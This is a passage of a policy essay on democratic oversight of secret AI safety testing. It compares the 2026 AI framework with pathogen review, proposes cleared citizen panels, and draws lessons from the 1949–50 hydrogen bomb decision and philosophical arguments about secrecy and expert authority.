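The public also couldn't see how proposals were selected for review. Staff at funding agencies decided which proposals met the framework's definition, and in its first several years they referred only three projects. There was no public list of the proposals they decided not to refer. A 2023 report by the health department's inspector general found that the National Institutes of Health had not referred a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for review because it had concluded that the research fell outside the definition. The grant funded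 work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Whether or not that conclusion was right, outsiders learned of it only after the grant had become a national controversy. In the same month, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not given funding agencies a clear standard for what they should "reasonably anticipate".

The table compares the two systems, taking pathogen review as it worked under the 2017 framework.

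| Item | AI testing in 2026 | Pathogen review from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| That a review exists | Public in general, but outsiders can't tell which models the government has tested | Public in general, but there was no list of proposals that agencies chose not to refer |
| Legal basis | Withheld; the order cites no specific statute | Public: conditions that the department set on its own funding |
| Criteria | Subject public; benchmarks, threshold and rules for choosing partners secret | Eight published criteria |
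| Who decides | NSA director for the threshold; unclear for partners and for disputes | Department public; reviewers' names secret |
| Outcome | No regular publication; companies announced some decisions | First approvals unannounced until a journalist reported them |

Pathogen review was clearly more open about its law and criteria than the AI framework was. Danger is unlikely to explain the gap, since describing how to make a bird flu virus more contagious is at least as hazardous as describing what counts as a powerful hacking model. Timing explains some of it, because the biologists had stopped their experiments for three years, while the agencies writing the AI framework had 60 days and a stream of new models. Such a long consultation would be impossible before each model release, but the same rules apply to every release, so the government could consult the public on them while using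 a provisional version.

Both systems did badly at disclosing outcomes, and officials in each case cited confidential business information, whether from researchers competing for grants or from AI companies with customer lists. Such information is real, but it explains only why officials might redact parts of a decision, not why they would fail to announce it. The department could have announced that it had approved two influenza projects, and published a page on why the benefits outweighed the risks, without disclosing anyone's trade secrets.

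Later changes to the pathogen rules addressed some of these faults on paper. In May 2024 the White House's science office issued a policy that covered more kinds of research and made scientists and their institutions, rather than the funding agency, responsible for first identifying risky work. The policy never fully took effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in the meantime. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

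The 2025 order did contain a remedy for the problem Inglesby and Lipsitch criticised. It required officials to create a public source of information about the research programmes and grants the new policy would cover, including those the government had stopped, with exceptions for national security and intellectual property. The same administration has not offered a comparable list for AI models, although it could use the same exceptions.

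## Giving a panel of citizens access to secret evidence

Outsiders can learn from published rules how officials should judge a dangerous technology, but someone independent has to examine the evidence to find out whether officials judged it well. A judge, a legislator or an expert usually does this. A cleared citizen panel would give the job to a mini-public, a group of ordinary people, normally drawn by lot, who may see secret evidence and promise not to reveal it.

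Nobody appears to have given a panel of citizens access to secret evidence to weigh a question of public policy, on AI or anything else. But most elements of such a panel exist separately. American jurors have examined classified documents, a Norwegian committee searches the files of the intelligence services, and lawyers with security clearances argue for people who can't see the case against them. These precedents suggest that a government could manage the security risks, but they give less reason to expect that the public would believe the panel's conclusions.

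### Proposals so far

The closest proposal is in *National Insecurity*, by the philosopher Guerrero (2022). He argued that voters have very little control over national security policy because much of it is secret, the rest is complicated, fear pushes politicians towards doing more, and defence contractors have a great deal of money at stake. He suggested drawing about 300 citizens by lot for three-year terms and replacing a third of them each year. They would hear from experts, including on confidential matters, and would either make policy or review officials' decisions. Guerrero acknowledged that no such system has ever existed. He did not work out how the assembly would keep its secrets, though he wondered whether the rules need to differ much from those for members of Congress. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, reviews Guerrero's later book, which extends the idea to 20 legislatures chosen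 by lot, each with a single subject.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a process that mostly keeps citizens away from secret evidence. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they behaved properly. Specialists would diagnose any technical failure, partly because giving an assembly the details could create information hazards. This division of labour is sensible, but it is hard to judge behaviour well without some of those details. Citizens can't say whether a company acted responsibly when its safeguards failed unless they know what its staff had found out about the weakness, and when.

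In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries", which would judge between rival claims in a particular case by a standard fixed beforehand. This is a much narrower task than legislating. Bagg worries that people with no political experience need a lot of training before they can write laws, and that whoever trains them can steer them. A jury with one clear question needs little preparation, which leaves less room for steering. The argument is even stronger for secret evidence, because nobody outside the room could notice the steering.

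### The question, the lottery and the vetting

Someone first has to decide what to ask the panel. Suppose an agency has tested a new model in secret and announced that it is safe to sell. A good question would be whether the secret evidence supports that announcement, which people who aren't engineers could probably answer within a few weeks. Asking instead whether the model is safe would force the panel to repeat the testers' work, and asking how to govern such models would be the kind of open-ended task that Bagg warns about.

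The panel could also ask whether the tests are any use. In The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public can't scrutinise the quality of the benchmarks companies are meeting.

Organisers of ordinary mini-publics usually avoid yes-or-no questions, since the aim is normally a list of practical recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied deliberative panels around the world for the OECD, repeat this advice. A cleared panel has good reason to ignore it, because a yes or no reveals very little about the evidence and a facilitator can't easily slant the wording.

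The lottery normally has two stages. Organisers invite a large random sample, then draw the panel from those who accept so that it matches the population on traits such as age, gender, region and income. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that 59 percent of the processes they studied worked this way. The organisers also choose the size of the panel, whether to pay its members, and whether the panel should match the population's opinions. For AI it probably should, because few sceptics would trust a panel that happened to consist of enthusiasts.

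Vetting can then undo much of this work. In a hypothetical example, a minority makes up 15 percent of the population. Half its members pass the background check, perhaps because many have family abroad, while 90 percent of everyone else passes. Of every 1,000 people drawn, 75 from the minority and 765 others remain, so the minority's share falls to about 9 percent. If the organisers choose 30 people at random from those who remain, the minority will get two or three seats on average, instead of four or five. The chance that it gets none rises from under 1 percent to about 6 percent.

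The organisers could correct the numbers by drawing twice as many candidates from the minority, but they would still get only those who pass vetting, whose opinions may differ from the opinions of those who fail. For example, someone with relatives in a country that American agencies spy on may have thought harder than most about whether those agencies should have better hacking tools.

The invented pass rates are steep, but vetting does treat such people differently. In March 2024, Norway's EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services, criticised the armed forces' security department for being slow to clear conscripts with connections to other states. Two years later, the committee reported few signs of improvement in its *Annual report for 2025* (2026).

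Whoever does the vetting can use it to keep out critics, and if the agency under review runs the checks, it chooses who reviews it. Norway gives the services that the committee inspects no say in vetting the committee's members. The administration of the Storting, Norway's parliament, clears the members, and anyone it rejects can appeal to the parliament's presiding board.

Another option is not to vet the members at all. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan 2013), a guide for American judges, explains that jurors may see classified evidence without a security clearance. The courts' security rules do not require jurors to be investigated, and they advise the judge to consider warning the jury not to disclose what it learns. In the 1986 trial of Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union, the court allowed secret recordings to be played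 through headphones so that the public couldn't hear them.

However, jurors see only a small selection of secrets. Prosecutors can drop a charge if the evidence is too sensitive, and judges often replace a document with a summary or an agreed statement of fact. In 1977 a federal appeals court decided that a dispute between two defence companies involved too much classified material for a jury to hear. A panel reviewing a whole programme of AI tests would be in much the same position as a jury in that case.

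A government could reasonably match the vetting to the material. A panel that sees only success rates, costs and test conditions needs no clearances, because Britain's AI Security Institute publishes that sort of information. Members who must look at working attack methods would need clearances, but a panel will seldom have to see those methods to judge whether officials told the truth.

### The oath and the chance of a leak

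Members would then swear to keep the evidence secret. Someone must decide how long this duty lasts and what the penalty is for breaking it. Members of Norway's committee can go to prison for up to a year for breaking their duty of secrecy. A citizen panel would need a penalty of this kind, along with a named judge or parliamentary committee whom members could legally tell about apparent wrongdoing.

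The chance of a leak grows with the number of panel members, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 members independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 26 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other panel sizes.

| Members | Chance of a leak if each has a 1% chance | Chance of a leak if each has a 0.1% chance |
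|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

An assembly of the size Guerrero suggested would almost certainly leak at the higher rate, but a small panel would reflect the population much less accurately.

The panel's 26 percent chance of leaking the secret overstates how much risk it adds, because officials and contractors may leak the same secret anyway. Suppose 1,000 of them already know it and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63 percent without the panel of 30 and about 73 percent with it. An agency that objects to a panel should have to say how many people already have access.

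The harm from a leak also depends on what leaks. If a member tells a newspaper that the model succeeded in nine attacks out of ten, the leak will annoy the agency but won't show attackers how to carry out an attack. Members don't need copies of anything, and they can leave their notes in the building.

### The hearings

American courts hold closed hearings on classified evidence in a room that a security officer has inspected. Documents go back into an approved safe afterwards, and nobody discusses them on an ordinary phone. The officer comes from the Justice Department but serves the court in a neutral role. A citizen panel could adopt this procedure, though it would do better to employ its own security officer if the Justice Department had an interest in the outcome.

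A harder problem is making sure that members hear both sides. The American federal grand jury shows what can happen when they don't. It consists of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret, swear not to disclose what they hear, and decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone. Its form closely resembles that of a cleared citizen panel, but only the prosecutor presents a case. According to Justice Department figures for 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Many of those cases never needed a grand jury, and prosecutors tend to drop weak ones, so the comparison exaggerates how readily jurors side with prosecutors. The record still counts against letting only one side present its case.

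Legal systems that use secret evidence sometimes appoint a cleared lawyer to argue the other side. In Norway, when the security police ask a court for permission to bug or secretly film someone, the court appoints a lawyer to represent that person. The person doesn't know about the request and never meets the lawyer. The EOS Committee examined Oslo District Court's rulings in terrorism and espionage cases over a limited period. The lawyers had no objection in 84 percent of the rulings, objected to part of the request in 10 percent, and objected to all of it in 6 percent. None of their appeals succeeded.

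The figures could mean that the police asked only for measures the law clearly allowed, which left the lawyers little to object to. But the lawyers may also have lacked the facts they needed to object, since a lawyer who can't speak to the client can't find out, for example, that a suspicious trip was for a cousin's wedding. American defence lawyers with clearances face a milder version of this problem, because judges sometimes forbid them to share classified evidence with their clients.

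To soften the effects of secret evidence, some British courts have used "special advocates" since 1997. These are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court agrees. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. A citizen panel could adopt the same rule on behalf of the public. The agency would publish the gist of its evidence before the hearings, outside researchers would send in questions, and cleared experts who doubted the agency's conclusion would ask those questions in the closed sessions.

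Those experts would need time with the model and preferably the chance to run their own tests. They could challenge the agency much less effectively if they could only look for flaws in its report. Someone outside the agency should also choose the experts.

Secret briefings of legislators show that access to secret evidence is of little use without help evaluating it. American agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed, but they have sometimes briefed only a handful of senior members. In July 2003, after one such briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. A citizen on a panel would need at least an independent technical adviser and other members to talk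 to.

Panel members should be able to look for evidence as well as receive it. Norway's committee can search the services' computer systems directly, and the services don't learn what it searched for. The services must comply with its decisions about what it needs to see, although they can have a protest printed in its annual report. But the committee can't see the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive material, such as the identities of its human sources, until the service no longer considers it so sensitive. The committee also can't demand ministries' internal documents.

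A panel will also meet refusals to share evidence, and needs a rule for them. In a 2006 American case about funding for Hamas, the judge privately heard evidence, withheld from the defence, about the credibility of Israeli witnesses. To make up for this, she drew no conclusions from it in the government's favour, and compared the effect to a thumb on the scale for the defendant. A panel could treat evidence the same way if the opposing experts hadn't been allowed to see it.

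The timetable may be the most serious practical obstacle. The average citizens' jury in Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's study met for about four days over five weeks, and almost all the processes with available figures took at least five weeks to prepare. The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. Organisers would therefore have to draw and clear a pool of citizens in advance, perhaps a hundred at a time, and choose each panel from it by lot when a model arrives. Members of a standing pool would gradually learn the subject. If they served for years, they would also get to know the officials, and Bagg's case for using amateurs would weaken.

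### The secret finding and the public statement

After the hearings, members vote and write two documents. One is a secret finding that gives their full reasons to whoever must act on it. The other is a public statement, which has to be safe to publish, and the agency will want to control its wording.

Norway's experience is fairly encouraging on this point. The intelligence services decide what is classified, and the committee that oversees them must accept their decision. When someone complains of unlawful surveillance, the committee can say only whether the complaint contained valid grounds for criticism. The complainant doesn't learn what the service did unless the service or its ministry agrees.

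Even so, the committee can publish serious charges. In November 2025 it reported that the foreign intelligence service had unlawfully stored the subject lines of emails crossing the Norwegian border. The law allows the service to keep bulk records of who contacted whom and when for up to 18 months, but it may store the content of messages only in a targeted way, within limits set by a court. A subject line is content, as the service agreed. The committee explained which rule the service had broken and why it mattered without revealing whom the service was watching.

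The members who did this work are not ordinary citizens, though. The Storting elects them and has asked for people with varied experience. According to the EOS Committee, the six members serving since October 2026, when one seat fell vacant, include two former defence ministers, a judge and a professor who works on computer security. Nobody who has worked for the services can be a member, and most members are not technical experts, but they know how governments operate. A permanent staff prepares their cases. The precedent shows that part-time outsiders with this kind of help can find unlawful conduct in secret files.

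A citizen panel's public statement could give the question, the number of votes on each side, the kinds of evidence members asked for, and any request the agency refused. It could also state whether the agency's public summary was misleading. The agency might strike out a sentence on security grounds, but it should have no power over the vote, and the panel should be free to say that something is missing. If the panel published a vote of 16 to 14, the public would learn that the decision was close, and the figures would be of almost no use to an enemy.

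The remaining choice is whether the panel's findings are binding. Most mini-publics only advise, and the authority concerned is expected to explain why it accepts or rejects their recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found information on how authorities responded in 55 cases. Authorities carried out more than half the recommendations in 76 percent of these cases and none in 11 percent. Officials have less reason to cooperate when the recommendations are secret, because journalists can't ask why they ignored a particular recommendation, and a legislative committee with security clearance would have to ask instead.

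### What the Cambridge board did with open evidence

The best-known case of lay people judging a dangerous technology involved no secrets. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments that July, and the city created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it on what to do next.

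The board had eight members, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. The city manager appointed them instead of drawing lots, and none worked on recombinant DNA. They spent about 100 hours over several months hearing scientists and discussing the evidence. In one session, they had scientists on each side argue the case as if in court.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal safety guidelines, with extra local precautions such as supervision by a city committee and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month, and the research resumed. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

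The case is good evidence that a small lay group can follow a technical argument and reach a sensible compromise, given enough time. It also shows what would be lost if the panel were secret. Because the board's report was public, scientists who disagreed with it could point out mistakes, and residents could follow the reasoning and decide whether it convinced them. When companies began to do the same kind of work, the city could revise its rules, since everyone could see what the old ones had assumed. A secret panel could hear the same witnesses for the same 100 hours, but the public might see only its vote and a page of explanation.

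### The case for citizens and the case for closed doors

The strongest argument for involving citizens in a subject close to AI security is also about open evidence. Peter Shane (2012), in *Cybersecurity Policy as if "Ordinary Citizens" Mattered*, proposed that a national commission gather about 300 randomly chosen Americans for a weekend to discuss questions such as how much authority the Defense Department should have over protecting civilian networks. He favoured a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer a survey, read briefing papers that all competing interests have accepted as fair, discuss them in small groups, question opposing experts, and answer the survey again in private.

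Shane, a law professor, had a low opinion of the usual alternative to a citizen panel, which is to ask for public comments. In 2011, two government departments asked for comments on how companies should warn customers when criminals had hijacked their computers. Nine comments arrived by the deadline, and a ten-day extension brought in 18 more.

Citizens can't judge engineering, but Shane thought that many cybersecurity decisions involve competing values and priorities, which are "the ordinary stuff of politics". A choice between better defences and quicker recovery after an attack, for example, depends partly on what people are willing to pay and put up with. Officials at the Federal Communications Commission had asked him what the public could possibly tell an expert agency. He replied that experts overestimate what they know, give too much weight to their own field, and fall into routine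 ways of thinking.

Critics also argue that groups make their members' errors worse, drift to extremes, or let confident people dominate. Shane cited Fishkin's evidence that deliberative polls largely avoid these problems. A study of five American polls found that no gender, race or other demographic group dominated. In 15 polls, small groups moved towards the average view about as often as away from it. Shane credited balanced briefings, trained moderators and the fact that participants don't have to agree on a verdict. He conceded that a truly random sample is expensive, but thought it worth the money in a country with so little trust in its institutions.

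Some of these safeguards, such as moderators and a private ballot, would work just as well for a panel with security clearance. Others depend on publicity. Shane wanted all the materials online and a television documentary about the discussions, partly so that 300 people could inform millions. He also relied on each interest group to check that the briefing papers were fair to its side, and most of those groups couldn't read secret papers. His proposal makes a good case for giving citizens a public summary and asking them how much risk to accept, but a much weaker one for a panel whose evidence only a few cleared people can check.

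In *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues that legislators should deliberate in secret, but only if outsiders have specific ways to hold the process to account and the participants are selected in a particular way. He thinks that secrecy under those conditions gives democracies the benefits of private discussion without its drawbacks.

Kogelmann was writing about elected representatives who discuss laws in private. Once they finish, everyone can read the bill they agreed on and judge it on its merits. Voters can't do that with a finding about a secret test, because its merits depend on what the test showed. His two conditions are still useful for a citizen panel. The agency must not control the selection, and an outsider, such as a judge, should be able to read the full record and say whether the hearing was fair.

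### Whether the panel only moves the problem

The most serious objection is that panel members who can't give their reasons are asking the public to trust them, just as the experts were. Legislators can face a similar problem. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, so voters had to decide whether to believe him without knowing. Little changed until June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

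Guerrero replies that a panel drawn by lot resembles the public, so its conclusion is evidence of what other citizens would have concluded from the same material. A retired teacher in Ohio can think that people rather like her saw the evidence and were reassured. She has no such reason to identify with a panel of government cryptographers.

The strength of this reply depends on how closely the panel resembles the public, and secrecy reduces that resemblance in two ways. Vetting excludes some kinds of people more than others, and the risk of leaks keeps the panel small. Members of the minority in the example above, with two or three seats instead of the four or five they should have, would have less reason than the teacher to treat the verdict as their own.

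Bagg offers a different reason to trust lay members, one that doesn't require them to represent the population. Twelve trial jurors are a poor sample of the public, but they serve on one case and have no career in the justice system to protect. A panel member who goes back to driving a bus next month likewise has nothing to gain from pleasing an AI company or an intelligence agency. This independence helps most when the public suspects officials of dishonesty, such as classifying a test result because it embarrassed them. A panel of honest outsiders could resolve that suspicion quite well.

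Giving a citizen panel access to secret evidence helps much less when the doubt is about competence. If two cleared experts disagree about whether a model's safeguards will hold, the members have to choose between them, and they may choose the better speaker. The 18 cleared experts who voted on the second bird flu paper split two to one after reading everything. Thirty lay people would not have resolved the scientific question, though they might have had a better claim to decide how much risk was tolerable.

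Evidence about public trust comes mainly from open panels. In 2004 an assembly of about 160 citizens in British Columbia proposed a new voting system for the province. In a referendum the next year, 58 percent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 percent it needed. That is a lot of support for an unfamiliar system designed by people nobody had elected. In a second referendum in 2009, support for the same kind of system fell to 39 percent. By then the assembly had largely dropped out of the news, but the campaigns had also changed, so it is unclear from the two votes how much of the original support came from trust in the assembly's members.

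Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė link public trust to whether people can see participants like themselves and look at the information those participants received. They also cite research which found that outsiders consider a panel more legitimate when it is as representative and inclusive as possible. A panel with security clearance would be at a disadvantage on both representation and public access to information. The goodwill people feel towards juries and citizens' assemblies may not extend to a panel that meets in closed sessions.

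The organisers could reduce the need for trust by running an experiment. They would draw 60 vetted citizens and split them in half at random. One half would see the secret evidence, and the other half only the public summary. Both would hear from opposing experts and vote on the same question, perhaps whether the model should go on sale, and the organisers would publish both results. Since everyone would have passed the same vetting, the vetting couldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

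If the two halves voted alike, the public would have some reason to think the summary was good enough for its own debate. If 20 of the 30 who read only the summary wanted to allow the sale, but only 8 of the 30 who saw everything did, citizens would know that the secret evidence was more worrying than the summary, without learning what it was. With 30 people in each half, the gap would have to be about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

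## Judging experts whose evidence cannot be seen

When a panel of citizens or a committee of physicists examines secret evidence, everyone else has to decide how far to believe them. Americans faced this problem in 1949 and 1950, when their government decided to build the hydrogen bomb. Historians can now compare the secret advice that President Truman received with what the public knew.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

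In September 1949 the United States detected traces of the first Soviet atomic test. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one in hydrogen. The AEC, which ran the nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for an opinion. Their chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

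Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington at the end of October. In its secret report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight supported making that effort. Their technical objections were that a design could be tested only by exploding it, and that the bomb might cost more than ordinary atomic bombs for the area it destroyed. They also objected on moral grounds, because the bomb's power had no upper limit and anyone who used it would kill vast numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it.

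The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy. They suggested that the statement could name the main fuel and describe the scale of the destruction, but didn't need to explain how to ignite the fuel. The AEC's members then split three to two against the bomb. They told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that the problem could not be "finally resolved within the Commission", and all five called for public discussion.

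By then Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado had given the secret away. In a television debate on 1 November about whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic programme, he argued that there wasn't. To show what talkative scientists might reveal, he announced that they wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, recounts that hardly anyone noticed until The Washington Post put the remark on its front page on 18 November.

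Truman responded by forbidding officials and scientific advisers to speak about the bomb in public. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes the press debate that followed, in which the people who knew most could not take part. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the project in a seven-minute meeting. He told the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, that there had been so much talk since Johnson's remark that he had no real alternative. The leak probably hastened the decision without giving the public much of a debate.

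A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 percent in favour of the bomb and 18 percent against. About half of the respondents wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before going ahead. That month, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, although nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work.

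### Which points needed secret facts

The disputed points needed very different amounts of secret information.

| Disputed point | Did judging it require secret facts? |
|---|---|
| Could scientists make the bomb work, and how soon? | Yes, about how to ignite the fuel |
| How many atomic bombs would the country give up to build it? | Mostly, about how much material its reactors could make |
| Would the Soviet Union build one anyway? | In principle, but insiders had little to go on |
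| Is it right to own a weapon that would mainly kill civilians? | No, beyond a rough idea of its power |
| Should the United States propose a ban first? | Very few; Truman had already announced that it could detect a Soviet test |

The dispute over Soviet intentions is the most revealing, because both sides had clearances but little evidence, and any newspaper reader could have made their arguments. Oppenheimer told a colleague that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans did not. Strauss wrote to Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

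Outsiders could partly judge even the bomb's military value. Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, used the rule that the area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore destroys about 100 times the area. Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted the bomb, asked what moral difference there was between one weapon that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that did the same. Citizens could have debated that question without knowing how to build either weapon.

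Oppenheimer said on television in February 1950 that the relevant facts were "of little use to an enemy" but fundamental to understanding the policy. He was right about the last two rows of the table. He was also mostly right about the third row, because the secret files held so little on Soviet plans. In March the AEC nevertheless barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified technical aspects of the weapon, though it later modified the order.

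### Dahl's case against guardians

In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), which compares democracy with what he calls guardianship, rule by a small group who are supposedly better qualified than everyone else. The idea is as old as Plato.

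In an extract from the book, Dahl says such rulers would need to know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and would need the virtue to pursue it. A weapons scientist may know a great deal about how to achieve a goal, including how far a fireball reaches, without having any special insight into which goals are worth pursuing or which cities it is right to threaten.

In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko identifies three arguments in Dahl's work. The first is that ordinary people are no less competent than any elite in matters of moral truth. The second is that an elite that did know the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled that elite. The third is that only the people themselves can say who belongs to the elite.

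The hydrogen bomb decision supports the first of these quite well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the advisers' moral objections, arguing that it was folly in war to debate whether one weapon was more immoral than another. Clearances and expertise had not brought the two groups any closer on that question. Several advisers also changed their minds. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the bomb during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, supported it again from 1947, and opposed it in October 1949. Teller, who favoured the bomb throughout, agreed with Dahl about who should decide. In an article urging physicists to return to weapons work, he wrote that the responsibility rested with the American people and their representatives.

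### The best case for leaving it to experts

Defenders of expert rule can reply that technical and moral questions are hard to separate. Someone might have tried to avoid the dilemma of 1949 by proposing small hydrogen bombs for use against armies, but the advisers explained that these had no chance of being an economical alternative to atomic bombs. The choice was therefore about destroying cities, and a citizen who didn't know this could have spent months on the wrong moral question.

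Shaveko also disputes Dahl's claim of equal moral competence. Governing takes virtues and skills, and some people inevitably have more of them than others. A doctor who has sat with many dying patients may well be a better judge of some questions about dying than a person who hasn't.

Public debate can also do damage. Hans Bethe, a physicist who opposed the bomb, did not want a public controversy because he feared it would push the Soviets into a race. Leo Szilard, another opponent, thought the public wasn't ready to judge. Polls gave his view some support, since most of the public backed the bomb even though the experts had urged restraint.

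These are good reasons to let experts frame the options and to consult them before anyone votes, but weaker reasons to let them choose. Public opinion in January 1950 is poor evidence of what informed citizens would have thought, because the public had heard a senator's boast and a few weeks of press comment, while the government forbade its own scientists to explain their objections. Even an informed American vote would not have settled everything. *The arsenal and the ballot box* objects that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because its bombs might kill foreigners who have no vote. This objection applies just as much to letting a country's experts decide.

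### Mokrosinska's defence of secret authority

One can defend secrecy without assuming that experts are wiser than citizens. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, starts from the view that people have a duty to obey a democratic law because of how their representatives made it, even if they think its content mistaken. Philosophers call this kind of authority content-independent. Mokrosinska argues that if citizens can authorise a policy without agreeing with its content, they can also authorise it without knowing its content, even when officials hide it deliberately. Citizens do have to know and approve the rules under which officials make such policies.

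On this view, Dennis Thompson was wrong to think that a secret policy lacks authority until officials are open about the secrecy. Mokrosinska agrees with him that openness about secrecy helps citizens hold officials to account, but doesn't think it is enough.

The defence holds only if secret policies respect the constraints that citizens have set, such as justice and equality, and someone can call officials to account. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), also by Mokrosinska, restricts the argument to shallow secrets, because an order not to seek certain information can't bind people who don't know the order exists.

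It is also not enough for officials to say that secrecy was necessary. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) argues that no rule can limit a power based on necessity, because officials can always claim that a new emergency falls outside the old rule. A shorter version of the argument, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), accepts that citizens may later have no reason to regret a necessary secret. That would vindicate the officials without showing that they had the authority to act.

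By these standards, the American debate over the hydrogen bomb began badly, because the public didn't know there was anything to debate. Truman's announcement in January 1950 turned the programme into a shallow secret, which the argument could justify. His secret production order in March is much harder to defend, because people who had heard the announcement had no reason to suspect a further decision. The classified benchmarks for AI models in 2026 could meet these standards, but the unreleased White House framework seems to fail them, because it contains some of the rules that citizens are supposed to approve.

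Authority over what people do is also different from authority over what they believe. A court can make a driver pay a speeding fine she thinks is unfair, but it can't oblige her to believe that she was speeding. Similarly, if a government announces that a secret test found a model safe, citizens may have a duty to let its maker sell it, but they have no duty to believe that it is safe.

### Does secrecy make expert judgment unavoidable?

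The claim that secrecy leaves no alternative to expert judgment is easier to assess as a formal argument.

1. A sound decision about a dangerous technology depends on certain facts.
2. Nobody can publish those facts without helping attackers.
3. People who can't see the facts can't judge the decision.
4. Only experts can see the facts.
5. Therefore, everyone else has to accept the experts' judgment.

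Premise 1, that decisions depend on facts, is true but incomplete, because decisions also depend on how much risk people will accept and on who should bear it.

Premise 2, that the facts are too dangerous to publish, is true of a working attack on unpatched software but not of much of what voters need to know. Oppenheimer's committee separated facts about the bomb's scale from facts about its ignition in a single weekend, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published success rates and costs in December 2026 without publishing its attack tools.

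Premise 3, that people can't judge what they can't see, is too strong. Citizens can decide in advance what should follow from each possible finding. For instance, they could decide that no company may release a model that can break into a hospital network unaided until hospitals have had three months to prepare. They then need an expert only to say whether a model can do this, and they can also judge the expert.

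Premise 4, that only experts can see the facts, is wrong because seeing them requires permission, not expertise. American jurors and Norwegian politicians have examined secret files without being specialists, and many specialists have no clearance.

The conclusion also relies on an unstated assumption that the experts agree. In 1949 the scientific advisers opposed the Joint Chiefs, and the AEC split three to two. An outsider told to accept the experts' judgment would have had to choose which experts to believe.

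Still, when a decision depends on a fact that nobody can safely publish, someone with access has to establish it, and everyone else has to decide how much to trust that person's word.

### Does secrecy make expert judgment unaccountable?

The second claim also has a simple form.

1. Experts are accountable only if someone can judge their explanations and penalise them.
2. Nobody can judge an explanation without seeing the evidence behind it.
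3. Secrecy keeps the evidence from everyone except the experts.
4. Therefore, secrecy makes experts unaccountable.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of accountability, and there is little reason to dispute it.

Premise 2, that judging an explanation requires the evidence, is usually true, but outsiders can sometimes judge an expert by whether a prediction comes true. If an expert predicts that no criminal will be able to misuse a model, and criminals then use it to shut down a port, anyone can tell that the prediction failed without seeing the secret evidence. This doesn't help with warnings that people heed, because if a model is never released, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

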